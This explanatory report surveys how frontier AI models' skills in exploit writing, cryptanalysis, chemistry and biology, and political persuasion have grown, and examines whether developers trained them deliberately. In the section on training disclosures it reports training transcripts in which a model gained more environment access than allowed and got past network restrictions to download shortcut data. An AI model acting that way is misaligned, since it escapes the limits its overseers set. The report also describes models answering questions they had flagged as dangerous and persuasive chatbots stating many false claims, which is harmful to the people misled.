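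In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) separated the stages more cleanly by giving models recent security patches and asking first for a crash that proved the model had located the flaw, then for a full exploit. On 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview produced 14 crashes and eight full exploits, while the newer Opus 4.8 produced 11 crashes and two exploits. On 21 Microsoft Windows patches, where the models had no source code, Mythos Preview produced 18 crashes and eight exploits, while Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes and no exploits. The gap between the models was clearly wider for exploits than for crashes, although triggering a flaw from its patch is easier than discovering one without a patch.

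Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. It completed 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks from start to finish, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic called the improvement over Mythos Preview modest. By then, OpenAI was openly building for cybersecurity. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026) reported that OpenAI released an improved version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding and helping to patch flaws, that same June.

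### What the developers disclose about training

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these capabilities. They describe the capabilities as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that whatever makes a model better at patching flaws also makes it better at exploiting them.

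The system card offers little evidence for or against this. It lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" meant to produce an assistant that behaves according to Anthropic's stated values. That description doesn't list the post-training tasks, and "private datasets" could include almost anything. Anthropic attributes the model's unusually fast general progress to specific advances by its human researchers but does not disclose the details.

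In October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the hacking skills of its previous models had been by-products of building generally useful assistants. For Sonnet 4.5, however, it had assigned a small research team to make the model better at finding vulnerabilities, patching them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

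The developer has not made clear whether it used the same material again. If it did, its denial could still be true of exploit writing, but "general improvements" would be an incomplete explanation of the skill.

OpenAI went through a similar change. When it released GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, it described the model as its strongest yet in cybersecurity. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* reports that the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first model OpenAI said it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities.

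The Mythos Preview card also suggests that the model may have practiced hacking during training without anyone intending it. Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.2% of episodes, the review flagged the model gaining more access to its environment than the task allowed. In about 0.01%, the model got past network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut. If the model finished the task in these episodes, training may have accidentally rewarded a little hacking. The effect was probably small at such low rates, but it would be neither explicit training nor general improvement in the usual sense.

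### Did Anthropic train the model on attacks?

Some outsiders suspect, without inside information, that Anthropic trained for the skill directly by adding a large number of cyberattack tasks to the reinforcement learning stage. Their main evidence is that the gains were very large in cyber, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other fields. A bigger pretrained model usually improves fairly evenly across fields, so a spike in one field usually means that someone trained for it. Attacks also make nearly ideal training tasks, because there is plenty of free software to practise on, success is much easier to check than to achieve, and Anthropic already had the environments it used for training coding agents and testing cyber skills.

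A company could plausibly have done this, but the pattern of gains is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Most of the dramatic gains come from tests that count only finished exploits, and giving no credit for partial progress can make a steady gain look like a jump. The improvement was less extreme on tests with more gradual scoring, going from 16 steps to 22 on The Last Ones and from 67% to 83% on CyberGym. Epoch AI's index is a better guide than any single test, and its lower estimate of 3 months ahead wouldn't need a special explanation.

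Mythos Preview was also ahead of trend outside cyber. Anthropic keeps its own version of the general capability index, based on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The rate of improvement on that index rose by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 around the time of Mythos Preview, depending on where the company placed the start of the change. The estimate has large error bars because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for the model. Outsiders also can't see how many of the benchmarks test code or security. Still, a broad acceleration is what we would expect if Anthropic's explanation is right.

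Some of the evidence favours the rival account. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks, from the much stronger April version that partners received. If both came from the same pretrained model, which is likely, much of the advantage came late, from post-training. This comparison doesn't show whether the later training tasks involved attacks or ordinary programming, but it makes the size of the pretrained model a poor explanation for the difference.

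Coding skill alone also seems insufficient for writing exploits. Opus 4.6 was a strong programmer and very good at finding flaws, but it could hardly write an exploit. Opus 4.8, a later model, managed only two on the Firefox patches and none on Windows, though this comparison is hard to interpret because Anthropic tried to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7, the model between them. Anthropic could reply that exploits need long chains of correct steps, so a model may have to reach some level of reliability before any of its exploits work.

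Evidence is mixed in cases where a company has disclosed security training. Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the larger Opus 4.1, did better on Cybench with one try per exercise than Opus 4.1 did with ten. Anthropic's team says it avoided training advanced exploitation. Cybench includes exploitation, so training in finding and patching vulnerabilities may have carried over to it. But Sonnet 4.5 also improved in other ways, and Anthropic hasn't published a version trained without the security work.

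OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows a much smaller effect. GPT-5.3-Codex was trained directly on security skills, but it only matched its predecessor on professional capture-the-flag exercises and scored 90% to its predecessor's 87% on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. It was still the first model OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, because it was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests.

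Anthropic's denial deserves some weight, because if the company had rewarded Mythos Preview for writing exploits on a large scale, many employees would know the statement was false. The denial is compatible with a narrower version of the rival account, in which Anthropic rewarded the model for finding flaws, reproducing crashes and writing patches, but did not regard any of that as training to exploit. Given what the company did for Sonnet 4.5, the most likely explanation seems to be this training combined with a great deal of reinforcement learning on ordinary programming. Exploit writing would then have come from training in closely related fields, including security itself.

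### What disclosure would settle it

A list of the post-training tasks and their reward rules would help most to answer this question, as it would for any skill close to one that a developer trained for. For Mythos Preview, the list would need to show how many tasks involved security, and whether they rewarded writing a correct patch or reading a secret file on a protected machine. Anthropic could publish the categories and proportions without releasing any task that would help an attacker. It could also say whether the vulnerability work from Sonnet 4.5 went into Mythos Preview.

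Scores from several points in training would also help. If exploit performance rose in step with programming throughout, that would support the general explanation, while a sharp rise when security tasks were added would count against it. A second training run without those tasks, like the one Briakou and colleagues did for translation, would be stronger evidence. Even a run with a smaller model could show whether programming practice alone produces any exploits, or at least progress on the intermediate abilities that ExploitBench scores.

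Outsiders can make a rougher check by comparing different companies' models that have similar general and programming scores. If exploit writing follows from general improvement, those models should write exploits about equally well. A model that does much better than the others probably had different training. The comparison becomes less useful as more companies train for security, because high scores across companies may then come from that training.

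### Breaking ciphers

Most of the flaws described so far are programming mistakes, but a cryptographic scheme can also fail because its mathematics is weaker than its designers believed. Finding this kind of weakness normally takes a researcher with years of training. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such findings by Mythos Preview.

The first concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme, or method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers built it to resist quantum computers and had submitted it for a US government standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a reduction by a factor of about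 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems. The project took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

The second was an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to estimate its safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far too slow to carry out and doesn't affect the full cipher.

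Both projects needed a small human contribution. The researcher on HAWK knew theoretical computer science but was no expert in that branch of cryptography, and mainly advised on organising the work. On AES, the model at first made no serious attempt, and wrote that nothing easy was left to find in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher replied with a few short notes insisting on new ideas. An evaluator who stopped after those first runs would have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

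Checking the attacks took longer than finding them. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in the AES attack, which no computer can run from start to finish. The HAWK attack was easier to check because it works in practice on small keys, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's team helped verify it.

Neither attack existed before, so the model can't have copied it from its training data. It did have access to the published research, and read widely in it before finding the weakness in HAWK. Anthropic presents the work as an application of the abilities behind recent AI results in pure mathematics. That fits the small-scale evidence that mathematical training improves other exact, stepwise work. But direct training would also be feasible, because a computer can check many attacks on weakened ciphers. The published account doesn't show whether the skill came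 from direct training or carried over from mathematics.

Other models besides Mythos Preview have at least part of this skill. In July 2026, researchers from Anthropic and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. According to The Hacker News, five models, including Mythos 5, each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between 6 and 12 full-strength ones. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

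The most serious findings are also the least documented. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

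Two laboratories reached such results separately, so a peculiarity of one company's training is a less likely explanation. The results could still come from general progress in mathematics at both companies, or from training on similar tasks. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and the statement gives no information about how they trained the models.

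## How much chemistry and biology do general-purpose models know?

Most evidence about models' skill in chemistry and biology comes from written questions with known answers, because a chemist has to run a suggested reaction to find out whether it works. General-purpose models now outscore specialists on these questions, often by a wide margin. There is less evidence from laboratories, and it is much less favorable to the models.

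### An early sign from GPT-3

Chemists have long trained small, purpose-built models to predict properties such as whether a molecule dissolves in water. Each data point requires an experiment, so the datasets are small, and chemists usually compensate by building chemical knowledge into the model by hand. In work published in 2024, Kevin Jablonka, Berend Smit and colleagues skipped that step. They rewrote each dataset as plain questions and answers, such as whether an alloy with a given formula forms a single uniform phase, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. With about 50 examples, GPT-3 classified alloys roughly as well as a dedicated model that other researchers had trained on more than 1,000. On many other problems it matched or beat conventional methods, especially when data were scarce.

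Fifty examples are far too few to learn metallurgy from, so pretraining must have supplied something useful. This may have been knowledge of chemistry, since GPT-3's training text mentioned metals alongside their properties, or a general ability to pick up patterns from a few examples. For molecules, GPT-3 often did best with systematic chemical names, which hints at real chemical knowledge because these names are common in ordinary scientific prose. But the names also spell out a molecule's structure piece by piece, which would make patterns easier to find even without that knowledge. Replacing each element's symbol with an arbitrary code would help separate the two explanations, because it would preserve the patterns but make anything GPT-3 had learned about the elements useless.

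### ChemBench

Jablonka's new research group then wanted to test models' chemistry skills more broadly but found no suitable benchmark. *Behind the ChemBench Paper* describes how the group collected and reviewed questions daily to build its own. Mirza and colleagues published ChemBench in 2025. Its more than 2,700 questions range from textbook facts to problems that need several steps of reasoning.

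The group did not know whether 20% or 80% would be a good score, so it asked 19 chemists to answer a subset of the questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at the time, scored nearly twice as high as the best chemist. Many other models beat the chemistry PhD students in the study.

A test that covers all of chemistry favours a model, though, because chemists specialise and few remember much about the branches they don't work in. A fairer comparison would give each expert questions from their own specialty, as virologists did next.

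### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that maintains it, says the test has 322 questions on practical laboratory virology. Many involve working out why an experiment failed, and some include images. The questions cover methods that could be misused but leave out openly hazardous material.

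Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a ten-statement question right about once in a thousand tries. Virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that this was better than 94% of the experts.

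The scoring makes the gap look bigger than it is. If someone judges each of n statements correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, then

chance of full credit = pⁿ.

With seven statements, the experts' score of 22% corresponds to judging about 81% of individual statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% corresponds to about 89%. These figures are rough because they treat each judgement as independent, which isn't true in practice. They suggest that the experts knew most of the material and that o3 made fewer mistakes.

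Later models improved slowly. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists a score of about 54% for that model, which dates from June.

SecureBio also maintains three related tests. One covers routine molecular biology, another covers work with pathogens of particular concern, and the third, World-Class Biology, requires written answers to questions that only a few specialists could answer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on all four tests.

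| Test | Experts | Best open-weight model | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 56% (text questions only) | 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 59% | 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% | 65% (GPT-5.5) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 48% | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The two virology scores aren't directly comparable, because Reflection AI used only the 107 image-free questions in a revised version of the test. Even so, open-weight models score close to OpenAI's on three of the four tests. They score much lower on World-Class Biology, the only one that requires written answers.

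### DualChem

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a comparable chemistry benchmark, released in October 2026. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, developed it with advice from the US government's AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its 600 questions come from chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, and each question could serve either legitimate research or harm. More than 30 models averaged about 50%, and the best scored about 67%.

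People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and about 48% with a language model's help. The help only raised their score to roughly what an average model scored by itself.

DualChem also measures whether models recognise risky questions and how they respond. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Their ratings of how serious the potential for misuse was agreed only weakly with those of human experts. So a model may know enough chemistry to answer a question without being able to judge what makes it dangerous.

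### Easy tasks that models fail

ChemBench found some odd weaknesses. o1-preview beat the chemists overall, but it correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions about how many signals a simple molecule should produce in a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. NMR is a standard laboratory technique, and each group of equivalent atoms gives its own signal. Chemistry students learn to count these signals.

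The way models receive molecules probably explains part of this. The chemists in the study saw drawings, while a language model usually gets a line of text, such as CC(=O)C for acetone, the solvent in nail polish remover. Counting the hydrogen signals requires recognizing that the two ends of the molecule are mirror images, so all six hydrogens are equivalent and give one signal. Adding a carbon makes CC(=O)CC, which breaks the symmetry and gives three signals. The change is obvious in a drawing, but one extra letter at the end of a string is easy to misread, so the comparison was not quite equal on these questions.

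Mirza and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in their answers, and the ratings were a poor guide to whether the answers were correct. A chemist who uses a model for advice on handling a chemical safely can't rely on it to flag its own mistakes.

These results come from older models, and better image reading and programming tools should help with structures. But the pattern hasn't disappeared. Georgia Tech's *AI Falls Short on 'Simple' Chemistry Tasks, New Study Finds* describes another benchmark, by chemists and computer scientists, that found gaps in leading models' abilities. High scores on questions that look hard are weak evidence that a model can do the easier work those questions seem to require.

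### Biology has risen more steadily than hacking

Claude Mythos Preview improved much less in biology than in writing exploits. On ExploitGym, it wrote about ten times as many working exploits as its predecessor. *Claude Mythos #3* (2026), a commentary on the release, reports that its score on questions about figures in biology papers rose from 75.1% to 89%, past the 77% that human experts get. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom the commentary quotes, therefore went too far when he objected that the model was "not even better at biology than the last model".

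Scores for OpenAI's models were similarly steady. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the virology score rose by about two points and the World-Class Biology score by about nine.

All-or-nothing scoring may have exaggerated the jump in exploit writing, but it can't fully explain the contrast with biology, because the Virology Capabilities Test gives no partial credit either. But a virology question needs at most ten correct judgements, while an exploit may need far more correct steps in a row, so a small gain in reliability matters more for exploits. Models can also practise writing exploits much more easily during training than answering virology questions. If some of the virology answer keys are disputed, which is plausible when experts average 22%, even a perfect virologist would score well below 100%.

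Developers' risk ratings are less informative about the pace of change because they use only a few broad levels, and a model can improve a lot without moving to a new one. OpenAI treated the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 as "High" in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. Notebookcheck reported that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, stayed at High for biology and chemistry. A rating alone also leaves out the developer's doubts and caveats. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but fell short of the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

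### Do the scores carry over to the laboratory?

Two studies with models from 2025 gave very different impressions of how much a language model helps a beginner.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no biology experience problems to solve on a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which put them ahead of the experts' 22.2%. Across all tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. (The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, which is somewhat larger than the ratio of accuracies.)

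The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and beginners using them scored 25.3%. Some participants presumably overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. Access to models also didn't help on a long virology task, where participants scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models would have helped mainly by finding it. An omission in the instructions and some refusals also make this result harder to interpret.

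The other study took place in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resembled producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

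The trial was also much less able to detect a benefit than planned. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Unlike the headline result, the partial results favored the model group. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they took about six fewer days. They also got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that language models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have been slightly harmful or quite useful, but they probably didn't triple the chance of success.

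Between the second week and the last, people with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success.

#### Missing hands-on skill, or bad advice?

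Many readers took the trial as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team at SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a task that starts with choosing materials and a method, a choice that can be made entirely at a computer.

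In the model group, 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, and so had a chance of succeeding. Of these, 12 finished the task, a success rate of 41%. The original analysis instead counted the 56 people who had requested the right materials, which gave a rate of 21% and suggested that most of them had failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

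Wrong advice from the models caused some of these failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also give better answers to badly written questions, which beginners tend to ask. A repeat of the trial today could well find a larger benefit. But better advice won't remove every obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly still failed.

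In November 2026, Reflection AI reported a study of whether two open-weight models help beginners plan a hazardous laboratory project. Twenty people without science backgrounds each had five hours to write a plan using one of the models, and nobody did any laboratory work. Eight of the ten people using one model scored zero, as did nine of the ten using the other. One participant earned about 85% of the first group's total points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps beginners, but the study had no group without a model, so it can't measure how much either one helped. Groups of ten are also too small to show reliably how often someone might do unusually well.

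#### Experienced scientists

Tests with beginners may be a poor guide to what models can do for professionals, who can spot bad advice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether models could choose which experiment to run next, a decision professionals make constantly. Its 20 tasks were built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. Each task gave the model everything the laboratory knew at the time but withheld the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Both models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

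A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the models had the relevant knowledge. They had trouble working out which knowledge mattered, something exam questions mostly make clear. Some of the lost marks may reflect reasonable disagreement, because the laboratory's actual choice wasn't necessarily the best one.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that leading AI agents scored below 20% on tasks that required replicating whole scientific papers. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with lab work.

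### Are these skills still untargeted?

GPT-3 was a fairly clear case of a model learning chemistry without being specifically trained for it. This is no longer true of the newest models, because developers now deliberately train them in science.

Reflection AI describes its models' scientific training in unusual detail. It selected scientific text and PDFs for pretraining, added material on science and "other niche knowledge" in a later stage, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and science problems. OpenAI is also measuring laboratory skills it wants to improve. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 routine tasks on raw experimental data and presents them as a step toward reliable laboratory assistants.

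The narrower skills that worry biosecurity researchers are harder to classify. Reflection AI's model, Beam, scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of the 13 open-weight models, although the company also trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Nothing in the company's account suggests that it wanted Beam to have these skills. They most likely came from training in neighbouring fields and from published virology, since the company's pretraining filters targeted duplicates, personal data and sexual content and weren't tailored to biological risks. Beam's first place isn't a sign of special training either, because the top five models scored within a point of each other and Beam came only eighth in general molecular biology.

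Deliberate science training may also help explain why models do better on tests than in laboratory work. Developers can easily reward a model for answering a question with a known answer, and most of the tests consist of such questions. It is harder to reward a model for choosing the next experiment, but LabBench shows that old laboratory records can be turned into tasks with marking criteria. A developer could train a model on similar records to make it a better research assistant, and this would probably also improve its advice on dangerous experiments.

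## Does persuasiveness grow with general ability?

To find out whether an argument changes people's minds, researchers have to ask them, because there is no answer key as there is for chemistry questions. Most evidence on persuasion therefore comes from survey experiments, some with tens of thousands of participants. In these experiments, even fairly small models can persuade people, and a model's post-training often affects how persuasive it is more than its size does.

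### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign some of them to read a model's message or argue with it in a chat. The rest form a control group, which gets no persuasion. Everyone then gives a final rating, and

persuasive effect = mean final rating (treatment group) − mean final rating (control group).

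If the treatment group averages 58 at the end and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or a tenth of the group may have moved by 80. Some researchers instead count the share of people who support a policy, which can give much larger numbers. Results from different studies therefore often can't be compared directly.

### Model size and single messages

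In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether bigger models write more convincing messages. They asked each of 25,982 American adults about one of ten policies, such as abolishing the electoral college. Beforehand, some read a message of about 200 words written by one of 24 models, some read one written by a human, and a control group read no message.

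Twenty-two of the models were open-weight, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned them all on the same 10,000 general instruction-following examples so that differences in post-training wouldn't distort the comparison. The other two were the leading commercial models of early 2024, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so a model with ten times as many parameters gained

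1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points.

Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters therefore adds as much persuasiveness as going from 70 to 700 billion, which costs far more. A curve that flattens at the top fitted the results better still, and it predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by only 1.25 points. Extrapolating that far is risky, and another curve that fitted somewhat less well predicts a gain of perhaps 5 points. But the flattening was already visible among existing models. One with 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus, and no model significantly beat the human messages.

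The team also scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody, while the two commercial models got full marks. Model size no longer predicted persuasiveness once the team controlled for this score. The score may reflect something else the team didn't measure, but the simplest explanation is that models become persuasive largely by learning to write a coherent argument. The open-weight models were not fine-tuned for persuasion, so they gained the skill mostly as a by-product of becoming fluent.

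### Which changes make a chatbot more persuasive?

A single message gives a model little chance to respond to the reader's doubts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more so.

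| Change | Added persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in pretraining | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
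| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet the newer one gained more persuasiveness than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing. This is good evidence that post-training matters. But the team couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model to persuade.

The team also tried training models specifically to persuade. Fine-tuning them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations barely helped. It worked better to use a reward model, which the team trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level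 with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

The prompt also made a difference. Of the eight the team tried, the one asking for facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The plain instruction did better than two established techniques, moral reframing (which appeals to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (which human campaigners use in long personal conversations). Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

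Many of those claims were false. The team used GPT-4o to check 466,769 of them, after comparing its judgements with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model also lowered the open-weight models' accuracy, but only by about 2 percentage points. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making more claims.

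The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift views by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. It is hard to say whether a chatbot that makes 22 claims in one conversation, about seven of them false, is persuading or manipulating.

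### Personalised arguments

Many people expected AI persuasion to depend on tailoring arguments to each person. The best-known evidence for this is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and political affiliation.

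When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between people. GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive debater 64% of the time (1.81 / 2.81), leaving out ties. Without the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

The article originally reported that personalised GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive than the unpersonalised version. In September 2026, an *Author Correction* by Salvi and colleagues changed the p-value for that comparison from 0.04 to 0.07. The estimated advantage is still large, at 49%, but the confidence interval is −3% to 128%. The experiment was too small to show whether personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

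Other experiments suggest that tailoring messages has a small benefit at most. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored and generic messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages. The 0.4-point gain in the much larger *Levers* experiments is probably the best estimate of the benefit for models of that period.

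### Campaign adverts, champion debaters and newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer models with real campaign material in two experiments with 19,145 people. A conversation with a model raised the share in favour of lower state college tuition fees for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a short campaign video. Some of the same researchers had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion in similar work with an older model.

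That looks like persuasiveness growing with general ability, but the ranking of models fits less neatly. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive in the first experiment and Sonnet 4.5 in the second. Grok 4 was last or nearly last in both, even though its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge.

The prompt asking for facts and evidence seemed to help Claude and Grok this time, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. GPT-5 often urged people to take some action when it had no such instruction, and conversations with such appeals tended to shift views more. So no single prompt is best for every model, and prompting advice that worked in 2025 may make a newer model less persuasive.

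*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against increasingly skilled people: ordinary survey workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Many of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

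| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage came largely from writing a lot quickly. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups that number was closely correlated with persuasiveness. But shorter replies leave less room for everything else too, so the experiment is stronger evidence that volume matters than that facts do.

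Even when limited to human speed, a general-purpose model was about as persuasive as a coached champion. Without that limit, Claude Opus 4.6 also outperformed fundraisers from a company that had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the model increased donations to the charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while the fundraisers increased them by 7 pence.

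### How persuasion differs from exploit writing

Exploit writing was nearly absent in Opus 4.6 and strong in Mythos Preview, but persuasion has no comparable gap between weaker and stronger models. In the *Levers* experiments, a small open-weight model had a persuasive effect of about 6 points, and the best combination of everything the team tried had an estimated effect less than three times as large. A propagandist can therefore still get a serviceable argument from a weak model that may be unable to write a working exploit.

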